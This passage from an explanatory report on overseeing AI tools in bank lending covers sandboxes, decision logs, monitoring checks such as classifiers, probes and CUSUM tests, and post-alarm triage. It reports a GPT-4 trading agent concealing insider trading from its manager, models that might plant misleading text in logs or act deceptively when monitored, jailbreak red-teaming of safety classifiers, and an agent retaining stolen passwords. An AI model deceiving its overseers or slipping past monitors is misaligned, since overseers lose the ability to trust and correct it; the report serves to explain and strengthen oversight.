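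A more serious concern is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Officials who have advised a firm for months may want it to succeed, and the AI Act requires them to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation". Buscemi and colleagues cite advice from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to involve consumers and civil society. Spain's AI bill would require authorities responsible for fundamental rights to participate, and a committee of academics advises on admission in Hong Kong. It would also help if officials who had not worked with the firm decided whether its trial had succeeded.

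Competition between sandboxes could make capture worse. Marcelin warns that providers may choose the least strict one. They have a strong incentive to do so because participation in any national sandbox is supposed to have the same legal effect throughout the EU. Common rules would reduce the problem only if each country had enough qualified staff to apply them.

Customers may also mistake a completed trial for an official endorsement. At the closing event in Spain, a minister's deputy for AI handed out diplomas for the 11 systems, and a vendor could display one in a sales presentation. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish a core form of sandbox, which offers mainly legal guidance, from an extended form with technical tests, so a firm could complete the core form without anybody measuring its product's error rate. The bank should ask the vendor for the exit report and check which version of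 the product the trial covered, on how many cases and with what kind of users. The report describes a different product if the vendor has since changed the model.

### Real stakes, real users and long use

Nobody can lose money in a technical sandbox, so people don't behave as they would if real money were at risk. A live trial involves real money, but its limits keep the amounts small. A fraudster gains little from deceiving a tool that handles 200 loans and may wait until it handles 50,000. The trial may therefore end without a serious attack, and the bank would be wrong to conclude that the tool can withstand one.

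Officers tend to check more carefully in a trial than in routine work, and customers may get more attention than they would later. An officer in a trial can spend an hour correcting a mistake that staff at a busy branch would overlook.

The passage of time is the hardest thing to reproduce in a sandbox. A trial of a year or more could show whether officers become less careful in their checks, but no practical trial lasts long enough to show which borrowers default. The bank therefore has to keep measuring after full release, including how often officers open the accounts and which loans default.

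## What should operational logs record, and who can use them?

After release, the bank can measure only what its operational log records. If the log doesn't note whether officers opened the accounts, nobody can work out a year later how often they did. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a log by whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including the inputs, retrieved documents, tool calls, output and any human intervention.

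### The record of one refusal

Suppose a packaging manufacturer complains in March that the bank refused it a loan in January because of debts it had already repaid. The bank looks up the request and finds this record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request and time | No. 20417, 14 January, 10:42 UTC |
| People responsible | Loan officer 318 for the memo; head of business lending for the tool |
| Model | Vendor's version 4.2, with its randomness setting |
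| System instructions | Version 9, in use since 3 December |
| Input | Draft a memo on borrower 771, new loan of $1.5 million |
| Tool call 1: document search | Permission: read this borrower's accounts. Result: accounts to September 2024 |
| Tool call 2: figure check | Permission: read the draft and the retrieved documents. Result: all 31 figures match |
| Output | "According to the latest accounts, total debt is $4.8 million" |
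| Officer's actions | Read the draft for six minutes, did not open the accounts, signed at 11:03 |
| Human override | None |
| Decision | Refused at 15:20 because of high debt |

The reviewer first looks for the source of the $4.8 million debt figure, which was the reason for the refusal. The figure matches the 2024 accounts that the search gave the model, so the model didn't invent it. But the borrower's file also contains accounts to September 2025, which show debts of only $2.1 million. These newer accounts arrived at 09:15 on 14 January, nearly an hour and a half before the officer requested the memo. The search missed them because it adds new documents to its index only at night.

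The automatic check passed the draft because it compared the figures with the same outdated accounts the draft had used. The officer could have noticed the newer accounts but never opened the file. To test this explanation, the reviewer repeats the request several times with the 2025 accounts, and each new draft gives the debt as $2.1 million.

The reviewer can then search for other memos with the same fault. The log contains 38 more requests made on a day when newer accounts had arrived but the search couldn't yet find them. The bank had refused six of those borrowers and can now reconsider their loans. If the log had not recorded which document the search retrieved, the reviewer couldn't have told an outdated figure from an invented one, and the bank might have blamed the vendor for a fault in the bank's own search component.

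### The model's own account

Ren and colleagues argue that reviewers should treat an AI system's explanation of its actions as a claim to test. They cite an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 act as a trader under pressure and gave it inside information. In most runs, GPT-4 traded on the information, and it usually concealed this when reporting to its manager. A log should therefore include any reasoning the model provides, labelled as the model's own account.

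Researchers who build trading agents tend to record this weak evidence and omit stronger kinds. Ren and colleagues checked published studies for five elements: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link between an order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and human intervention. The most complete study recorded three. Most of these systems are research prototypes, so banks may keep better records of the tools they use.

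Repeating a request is an imperfect test because a model can answer the same request differently each time. In one study that Ren and colleagues review, the most advanced models repeated their decision on identical inputs between 50 and 96 per cent of the time. One different answer therefore proves little, and the reviewer needs the version and settings to rule out a changed model. The bank can usually record only the version name the vendor gives it. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had built a prototype to check whether an output came from a particular set of parameters. A bank could trust the version entry more if vendors offered customers such a check.

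Logs for agents also need to record what the agent stores in memory and when it uses it. Ren and colleagues give the fictional example of a trading agent that reads a falsified headline on day 1, stores in memory that a company's outlook is good, and buys its shares on days 3 and 5. After a loss on day 9, only the memory record connects both purchases to the headline. Failures by teams of agents are even harder to investigate. On one test of failed team tasks, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time, but the decisive step only 14.2 per cent of the time.

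### Logging and monitoring

Logging keeps evidence, but someone has to monitor the logs to notice what they contain. The bank had proof of the error on 14 January, but nobody looked at it until the manufacturer complained two months later. Complaints reveal only some errors. If old accounts had made another borrower look healthier than it was, that borrower would have received its loan and had no reason to complain.

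An automatic check could have compared the date of the retrieved accounts with that of the newest accounts in the file and raised an alarm that morning. This check needs the same log fields as the later investigation, so the bank should decide what to log before it designs its monitoring.

### How to make a log trustworthy

An officer who faces blame for the refusal has a reason to change the log entry "did not open the accounts". US securities rules already address this risk for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves and their clients. Ren and colleagues explain that a broker-dealer that keeps electronic records must either use storage that prevents changes to saved records or keep an audit trail from which it can recreate any altered or deleted record. They add that neither these rules nor the EU's AI Act settles whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved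 documents and memory changes.

Software can also reveal changes by giving each record a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents and the previous record's fingerprint. If somebody changes one character of record 20417, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. A person who controlled the whole system could recalculate them all, so the bank should regularly send the latest fingerprint to somebody outside the lending department, such as the internal auditors. Fingerprints can't show whether a record was true when the software wrote it.

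The bank should synchronise all its machines with one reference clock and record every time in the same time zone, because the log entries come from several machines. If the document store recorded local time, two hours ahead of the search system, the new accounts would seem to have arrived at 11:15, after the draft, and the reviewer would wrongly conclude that the borrower had sent them too late.

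Neither the tool nor the team that runs it should control the log. Ren and colleagues treat any record that an agent can rewrite as the agent's own account, however detailed. They rank confirmation from outside the firm highest. In their example, the agent's books show 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800. If the memo tool ever enters loans, the bank should likewise use the loan-booking system's records as evidence, not the tool's own report that it made the entry.

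### Technical standards

Two standards for AI logs are in preparation. By June 2026, the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, while its European counterpart, EN 18229-1, was still open for comment (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). The European standard is meant to help providers of high-risk systems comply with the AI Act. It covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and which events deployers need for monitoring (VDE, *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*). Two vendors could therefore follow the same standard and log different things, so the bank should list the fields it needs in its contract.

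iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the international standard. That is less than six months before the EU's duties for credit scoring begin.

Engineers can already use the OpenTelemetry conventions, a common format for recording the steps and tool calls of AI agents. Ren and colleagues note that the conventions have no fields for finance, such as the date to which an input applies. That date explained the manufacturer's refusal, so the bank would have to add the field itself.

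### Privacy and no-retention contracts

A full log of 50,000 memos a year would put the confidential accounts of all the bank's business borrowers in one place. It would also contain personal data about their owners, which EU law forbids the bank from keeping longer than it needs. Many companies therefore want a contract with zero data retention, under which the developer deletes requests and answers after processing them.

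These contracts make misuse harder for the developer to detect. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one works, and the pattern may not be visible in any single request. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on about 50 organisations in which an AI agent kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Anthropic warned in *Previous goals* that offering zero retention to every customer would "greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse.

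On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all requests to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that its staff can't read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers may read them in certain cases, such as when an automatic system flags possible harm. A log records each time a reviewer does this, and the reviewers can't alter it.

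Many regulated customers still found the policy hard to accept. After consulting more than 100 of them, including large US banks, Anthropic announced a compromise in September, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automatic systems search the data for patterns of misuse and send any alerts to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read the conversations. A public beta began in November. According to Pogorelec, the alerts contain no requests or answers, so the customer's staff must look up the conversations themselves.

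OpenAI had previewed a similar system in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI staff see only the type of risk and its severity. Staff can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer, who may appeal and share the underlying material.

Both systems protect confidential material well, but they rely heavily on the customer to investigate itself. This works if a thief has stolen an employee's password, because the bank wants to catch the thief, but it works badly if the managers who receive the alert are responsible for the misuse. OpenAI might then have to decide whether to cut off a large bank without having read any of its conversations.

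The bank would do better to keep full records of lending decisions and sample only minor uses, such as rewording an e-mail, than to keep a random tenth of all its full records. A random tenth would be enough to estimate how often memos contain errors, but there would be a 90 per cent chance that the manufacturer's record was missing, and the bank would have only about four of the 39 affected memos.

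The bank can replace borrowers' names in the log with codes, provided it stores the key separately. It should leave the figures and dates, since investigators need them. The log can store a digital fingerprint of the accounts instead of another copy. The fingerprint proves which version the model received, as long as the bank keeps the original in the loan file.

Short retention limits the damage from a leak. A legal hold stops deletion when a dispute or investigation is likely, but it can't restore records that are already gone. Under a 30-day limit, the vendor would have deleted the manufacturer's request in mid-February, weeks before the complaint. Access controls are therefore a better way to protect records that the bank must keep for years. Loan managers might see only their own team's records, and investigators might have to give a case number to open a record.

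### Who holds which part

| Holder | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Requests, documents, drafts, officers' actions, loan outcomes | Details of how the developer trained and changed the model |
| Developer | Model versions and test results; requests and answers for a short time, or not at all | What officers did with the draft and whether the borrower repaid |
| Cloud provider | Connection and access records; in some arrangements, stored conversations | The purpose of the request and the lending decision |
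| Suppliers of connected tools | The queries they received | The rest of the task |

OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days by default, but data that a model sends to another company's tool falls under that company's retention policy. The cloud provider's role also varies. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon operates the new safeguards and all the data stays within Amazon's systems.

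A regulator that wants the logs usually has to start with the bank. US examiners can inspect the bank's records, and the Bank Service Company Act lets them examine certain services that other companies perform for it. The EU's AI Act lets authorities request a high-risk system's logs from its provider, but only the logs the provider controls. If the customer alone holds the encryption keys, the developer may have no readable logs to provide. The bank's contracts should therefore require every supplier to preserve its part of the record on request and give it to the bank or the bank's supervisor.

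### Anthropic's plan to log its own development

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic plans to gather logs of all critical AI-development activities in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the company's published principles for its models. Anthropic calls this "eyes on everything" and aims to achieve it by 1 January 2027, though this is a public goal and not a firm commitment.

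The main benefit is that AI can read records that people never would. Reading the bank's 50,000 memo records at ten minutes each would take nearly five people a year, and an AI developer produces far more records. A central log also lets a reviewer connect events that look harmless on their own, such as a changed permission on Monday and a large file transfer on Thursday. But the log is an attractive target for thieves, and it gives the company a detailed view of its employees' work.

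A model used to examine another model's log may also share its blind spots, especially if both come from the same developer. The model under examination wrote part of the log, so it could insert text that misleads the reviewer. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that AI systems may become able to manipulate the evidence people use to judge them.

A reviewing model may also rely on the wrong clues. Ren and colleagues describe a simulation in which AI monitors searched for financial misconduct. When the researchers removed names that revealed each agent's role, the monitors' scores fell by 8 to 18 points on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A simpler detector, trained on labelled examples, did better.

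Ren and colleagues suggest that ordinary software should collect the records and repeat decisions, while an AI auditor only reads the results and drafts findings. The auditor would come from a different model family, have no power to change anything and cite a record for every finding. A person would check those records before signing. Using a different model family would reduce shared blind spots but not remove them. The developer would also have to either show its most confidential records to a competitor's model or run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers.

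The developer can test such a reviewer by planting known incidents in the log and counting how many it finds. Designers can only plant the kinds of incidents they think of, so a high score would be weaker evidence that the reviewer can catch a kind of sabotage nobody has imagined.

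## How does embedded monitoring work, and how much can it catch?

Comparing dates, which would have exposed the manufacturer's outdated accounts, is one of many checks a bank can build into its live system. Some checks can stop an action, while others only raise an alarm. How much a check catches depends on the information available to it and on how common the failure is, since a check that works well on a frequent error can be nearly useless on a rare one.

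### Five kinds of check

The simplest check is a rule on tool calls. When an agent asks to use a tool, ordinary software compares the request with a list of conditions before carrying it out. If the bank turns its memo tool into an agent, a rule could block every e-mail to an address that isn't in the borrower's file. The rule runs in milliseconds, costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time for the same request. But it would let through an e-mail to the right address with another client's accounts pasted into the text, because it checks only the address.

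A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as harmful and harmless. It can read the request, the answer or both. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the company's classifiers as versions of Claude instructed or specially trained to detect particular violations of its usage policy in real time. A classifier that reads an answer as the model writes it can stop the model before it finishes. Classifiers work best on material that resembles their training examples.

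A second model can read the transcript of a whole session, including the tool calls and their results. It may detect that ten steps, each harmless by itself, together moved a client's data out of the bank. This review usually happens after the session, and a careful reading can take nearly as much computing as the original work. The second model can also use the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence.

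Probes monitor a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally to produce each fragment of text. A probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, for instance that the request is harmful. Engineers find the weights using labelled examples. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation, and it can give a warning before the model acts. But a bank that rents its model can't see the activations.

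Drift statistics measure changes across many cases. For example, a monitoring system might track the share of memos with a wrong figure and send an alert when that share rises. The calculation is simple, but somebody usually has to identify the memos with errors first.

| Check | What it sees | Delay | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on tool calls | The requested action and its details | Milliseconds, before the action | Almost none | Harmful actions that meet every condition |
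| Classifier | Request, answer or both | Usually seconds, during the answer | From about 1 to 24 per cent extra computing in Anthropic's systems | Harm unlike its training examples |
| Second model | The whole session | Minutes to hours | Up to roughly that of the original session | Errors that it shares with the first model |
| Probe | The model's activations | Before or during the answer | Almost none once trained | Situations absent from its training examples |
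| Drift statistics | Rates over many cases | Hours to months | Mostly the time of people who check cases | Single failures, however serious |

### From four layers to cheaper classifiers

In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for monitoring models that might help somebody build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The plan, which Anthropic (2026) still keeps in its policy history, had four layers:

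1. Access controls would match the safeguards to the user, so that a vetted research partner could have looser ones.
2. Classifiers would read requests and answers in real time.
3. Slower checks would run afterwards. A cheap model would scan the text and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
4. A response team would look for new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round the safeguards, and quickly retrain the classifiers against them.

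Anthropic has since replaced much of the system in this plan. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, trained on examples generated from written rules, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. But they increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and made the model refuse another 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the replacement adds about 1 per cent to computing costs and refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless requests.

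In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, with a single classifier that judges each answer together with its request, since an answer can look innocent on its own. Hired attackers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50 per cent more to run.

To reduce the cost, they put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier reads every exchange and passes on about 10 per cent of them. It can't refuse anything itself, so its false alarms cost only some extra computing. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the small one a third of that, the average cost of using both is

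1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

The small classifier accounts for 77 per cent of this compute because it has to read every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced it with a probe, which uses almost no compute. When the probe flags an exchange, they combine its score with that of a separate classifier, because the two tend to catch different cases. The finished system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single large classifier.

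Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the finished system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is good evidence by the standards of the field, although Anthropic organised the test. Experts outside the programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to break the intermediate version, which had no probe. The classifiers also cover only weapons material, which experts can describe in written rules. The results are little evidence of whether a classifier could detect an understated debt with as little computation.

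Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction after each answer, and Claude then reports whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more words. The method also improves as the models improve.

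On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. But the first two percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they exclude harmful conversations that both missed. Self-assessment may also fail when a user has persuaded the model that a harmful request is innocent.

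Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes between monitoring the company's internal use of its models after the event and intervening to block an action. The bank could use the same distinction to decide where to put its checks. It would have to check e-mails before the agent sends them, because nobody can take them back, but could check a draft memo just before the officer signs it. A developer's monitoring can also be incomplete. METR reported in October 2026 that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

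### Ten harmful sessions in a million

Suppose that 10 of a million sessions are harmful. A check with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would flag 9 of the 10. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless sessions, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be real.

This is the base-rate problem. If b is the share of sessions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

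d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

When harm is very rare, most alarms are false. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would find only one more harmful session, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would remove about 900 false alarms.

Checking flagged sessions a second time is often the easiest way to remove false alarms. For example, a second check could remove 99 per cent of the false alarms while keeping 90 per cent of the real cases.

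| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | – |
| Flagged by the first check | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 8 | about 10 | about 45% |

If a person needs ten minutes to review each alarm, the review time falls from 168 hours to three. But the detection rate also falls, to 81 per cent of harmful sessions for the two checks together.

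The second check removes 99 per cent of the false alarms only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Both might flag a nurse's question about a fatal overdose, for example. If the second check kept 20 per cent of the false alarms instead of 1 per cent, 200 would remain rather than 10. This is a good reason to combine checks that look at different things, such as a probe and a classifier that reads text.

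With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, self-assessment would wrongly flag about 10,000 in every million harmless conversations. It is therefore better suited to choosing conversations for closer examination than to blocking users. Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse 0.05 per cent of harmless requests, which is still 500 per million, and the users affected notice immediately.

The right number of false alarms depends on how much harm a missed case could do. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, a classifier sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch. Anthropic accepted this because a missed request could help somebody develop a biological weapon, while a student whose question triggered the switch still got an answer. Anthropic then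 rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced these switches by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests.

The bank's problem is much easier because serious errors in its memos are more common. At the estimated rate of 1.2 per cent, 600 of its 50,000 drafts a year contain one. With the same 90 per cent detection rate and 0.1 per cent false alarm rate, the check would flag 540 of these and about 49 sound drafts. More than nine in ten alarms would be real, so the bank wouldn't need a second check. The harder part would be building a check that recognises serious errors that reliably.

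### Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test looks for a change in the error rate by adding up the evidence from one case to the next. A single memo can't show that the rate has doubled, and monthly averages don't help much if the bank checks 100 memos a month, since it would often find two errors by chance at the old rate. The statistician E. S. Page published the test in 1954 for inspecting products as they left a factory.

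Let p₀ be the normal error rate and p₁ the higher rate that the bank wants to detect. The test starts at S₀ = 0 and updates the sum after each checked case:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t)

If case t contains an error, x_t = ln(p₁/p₀). If it doesn't, x_t = ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)). The test raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h.

With p₀ = 1 per cent and p₁ = 2 per cent, each error adds 0.693 to the sum and each sound memo subtracts about 0.0102. One error therefore counts as much as 68 sound memos. While the true error rate is 1 per cent, the sum falls by about 0.31 per hundred memos on average and keeps returning to zero. It can't go below zero, so a period with few errors doesn't hide a later rise in the error rate. Once the error rate reaches 2 per cent, the sum rises by about 0.39 per hundred memos on average.

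The threshold determines how often the test gives a false alarm. If the cases are independent, there are at least e^h cases between false alarms on average. For a guarantee of 100,000 cases, h has to be ln 100,000, or about 11.5. The typical time to detect the change is then

11.5 / 0.0039 ≈ 2,900 checked cases

A service that handles 10,000 cases a day and checks them all would reach this number in about seven hours, after about 58 faulty cases. If it checked only 100 a day, it would need 29 days. By then it would have sent out about 5,800 faulty cases, twice as many as at the old rate.

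The bank would need three weeks if it checked every memo, but almost two and a half years if it checked 100 a month. Its plan to stop the tool when serious errors exceed 2 per cent in a monthly sample is therefore of little use unless the sample is large.

Accepting more false alarms is a poor substitute for checking more memos. If the bank allowed one false alarm every 5,000 cases instead of every 100,000, the test would still need about 2,200 cases to detect the change. Large changes take far fewer cases to detect. If the error rate jumped to 5 per cent, the same test would raise an alarm after about 460 cases.

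The calculation also assumes that one error doesn't make another more likely. But one faulty search index can cause errors in ten memos in a morning, and the sum may then jump without any lasting change. Xie recommends methods that account for such links between cases.

When nobody knows the right answers, the test can use an indirect measure. Xie's suggestions include how often people correct the output, whether answers agree with the retrieved documents, and the error rate for a particular group. These measures are easy to collect, but they can mislead. If officers correct fewer drafts, the drafts may have improved, or the officers may have stopped reading them. The bank should still have people check at least a small random sample of memos against the accounts.

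### Warnings before an agent acts

An agent that needs a borrower's accounts may write down a debt figure without opening them. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), by two analysts at Barclays, tests whether probes can predict such mistakes. The tests use two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, and recordings of tasks in which an agent decides at each step whether to answer directly or call a tool.

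Just before each step, the monitor averaged the model's activations over the last 32 fragments of text. A program called a sparse autoencoder then broke this average down into features that people can label, such as "password / account security". One probe used these features to estimate whether the step required a tool. Another estimated whether the next tool call carried a low, medium or high risk. Looking something up was usually low risk, while logging in to accounts or sending messages was high risk.

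The first probe was right on 75.3 per cent of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4 per cent for Gemma, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. In a replay of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2 per cent of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. But on the main GPT-OSS test, the probe gave a false alarm on 23 per cent of the steps that needed no tool. These would be far too many alarms for people to review, but the bank could respond automatically by telling the agent to look up the figure.

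The second probe's accuracy on GPT-OSS was 90.3 per cent, only slightly better than the 88.8 per cent it would have scored by rating every call low risk, since 876 of the 987 tool calls in the test were low risk. It caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and rated 17 of the others as low risk. It also wrongly rated 20 of the 918 calls that were not high risk as high risk. For the bank's agent, a rule that every loan booking requires an officer's approval would be safer, since it would catch every booking.

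Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels using lists of keywords, so the probes may not predict which actions would do the most damage at a bank. Probes on the unprocessed activations were more accurate on the main test, but Tatsat and Shater still prefer the labelled features because an auditor can see which ones triggered a warning. Their probes remained somewhat useful on a different set of tasks, but the thresholds needed adjusting. A bank would therefore have to run an open-weight model itself and recalibrate the probes on its own work.

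### Failures that standard measures miss

Some failures trigger no alarm because every component does what its designers specified. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes seven kinds from large live systems:

- An early mistake spreads. One system confused a client with a near-duplicate, fetched the wrong profile and applied the risk rules to it correctly. Each step passed its own checks, and the operators needed several days to notice.
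- A tool returns old or incomplete data without reporting an error.
- The output becomes repetitive while its average score stays the same.
- The same request gets different answers through different channels, such as a screen and a direct software connection.
- The decision is right, but the explanation names the wrong reason.
- Under heavy load, the system skips steps to answer in time.
- The system gets better at a measurable substitute, such as clicks, and worse at its real purpose.

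Pandey compares these with five standard measures: accuracy, two text similarity scores and two language model benchmarks. None detected more than two of the seven failures, and those only partly or with a delay. All five missed the same four failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports one case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the variety of the output fell 6.5-fold.

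The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody designed text-similarity scores or benchmarks to monitor a live system. Pandey also reports that his own framework detected all seven failures. His more useful advice is to compare signals from different parts of the system. When one profile service began to time out, the system used stored values and approved some requests it should have refused, but the logs recorded no failures. The operators could find the cause only by noticing that the slow responses and the odd approvals coincided. At the bank, the team that runs the document search and the team that reviews lending decisions may never look at each other's charts.

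Bajaj collected 36 production incidents that could be verified from sources such as court documents and regulatory filings, and classed 53 per cent as silent, meaning that they came to light through an audit, a complaint or a manual review rather than an alarm. For example, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip, and no component checked this against the airline's actual policy. The bank's outdated accounts were a similar failure. Other silent failures don't show up in any signal the system produces, so the operator needs a new source of evidence, such as an expert who reads the output.

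The 53 per cent figure doesn't measure how common silent failures are, because the sample omits incidents that nobody discovered or made public. The two studies are also not fully independent, since Pandey labelled incidents for Bajaj to test whether the categories were consistent.

Researchers have seldom tested monitoring in live use. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026). Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic journals and from vendors' claims. A vendor that offers the bank a monitoring product should therefore be able to say how many real errors the product found at another customer, how many it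 missed, and how those figures were obtained.

Naveed and colleagues also found that no source covered a whole system, from the incoming data to the business decision. Most monitoring focuses on the step where the model produces its output, which was the only component that worked properly in the case of the manufacturer's refusal.

### What NIST found

Rao and colleagues' March 2026 NIST report on monitoring deployed AI divides the field into six categories. The table applies them to the memo tool.

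| Category | Question | Example at the bank | Gap or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of memos with a wrong figure | Few reliable correct answers to compare with; drift is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Time to produce a draft | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to its users, and is its output good? | Share of drafts signed without opening the accounts | Little research on how people and AI affect each other |
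| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Hidden instructions in annual reports | Models may behave deceptively when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Memos about households, which the committee excluded | Complex rules; little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people? | Whether small firms in one region find it harder to borrow | No agreed measures of benefit |

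Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, and the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors. The bank has an easy place to start, because its log already records whether each officer opened the accounts.

Participants also complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and often didn't know what to measure or what to do when a measure looked wrong. Some warned of the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. The bank can measure response times to the millisecond, so it may track speed in detail but not whether the drafts mention breached loan conditions. Others cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score on it.

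Cost was another barrier. One participant thought that either monitoring must become cheap enough to be practical or companies must accept paying more. With the newer classifiers, cheap monitoring seems possible for some kinds of misuse, but people are often still needed to check accuracy. NIST's summary of the findings, *New Report*, leaves open how often to monitor, whether the effort should depend on the risk, and how to combine automatic and human checks.

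### Embedded supervision

In 2019 Raphael Auer, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, proposed "embedded supervision", in which regulators would monitor certain financial markets by reading their ledgers directly. Embedded monitoring differs because an organisation checks its own system.

Auer had in mind markets that run on a distributed ledger, a shared record of which many participants hold copies. A transaction becomes final when enough of them accept it. If a firm's loans and assets are all on the ledger, the regulator can calculate at any time whether the firm has enough capital to cover its risks. This spares the firm from compiling a report and the regulator from checking it against the books. Small firms would benefit most, because reporting costs them more relative to their size.

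The proposal depends on a trustworthy ledger, so Auer required that falsifying it cost more than anyone could gain by doing so. He also thought the method needs a working legal system, since a ledger can't make a borrower hand over a house. He thought its designers must also consider how firms will react to automatic supervision.

Regulators could also monitor AI by reading figures at their source. Each day, a regulator could receive a count of the bank's memos, the model version that wrote them, the share with mismatched figures and the share that officers signed without opening the accounts. It would see a sudden change within days instead of in the next quarterly report. If every bank used the same format, the regulator might also notice a pattern that no single bank could see, such as forty banks having the same problem on the day a vendor released a new version.

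An AI log lacks the reliability of the ledger in Auer's markets. The ledger entry determines who owns an asset, and the buyer and seller both have a reason to get it right. An AI log only describes what happened in a system that the bank controls. When the log records that an officer read a draft for six minutes, no other party has confirmed it.

Compliance is also harder to calculate than a capital ratio, because deciding whether a memo was misleading takes judgement. To find misleading memos automatically, the regulator would need its own classifier, which would also raise false alarms. Officers would adapt to the monitoring too. If they knew that the regulator counted unopened accounts, some would open a file and close it without reading it.

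Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because the checks can run where the data is held. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes safeguards for business customers that already work this way. A regulator could run its own check in the same way and collect only the counts, but it would still need the right to open individual records when the counts looked wrong.

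## What happens after an alarm?

When a check flags a draft memo, somebody has to find out whether the alarm is real and how far the problem extends, then decide what to switch off. This work takes time and trained people, and a service with many alarms may run short of both.

### From flag to decision

Suppose the bank responds to the manufacturer's complaint by adding the date check to its live system. In its first week, the check flags a draft about a haulage company because the draft uses the 2024 accounts even though the file contains newer ones. Software then holds the draft back so that no officer can sign it.

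The next step is triage, or sorting alerts by urgency. Software can do most of this by putting alerts about loans due for a decision that day at the top and grouping alerts that seem to share a cause. In this case, it finds 11 other flagged drafts, all about borrowers who sent scanned accounts.

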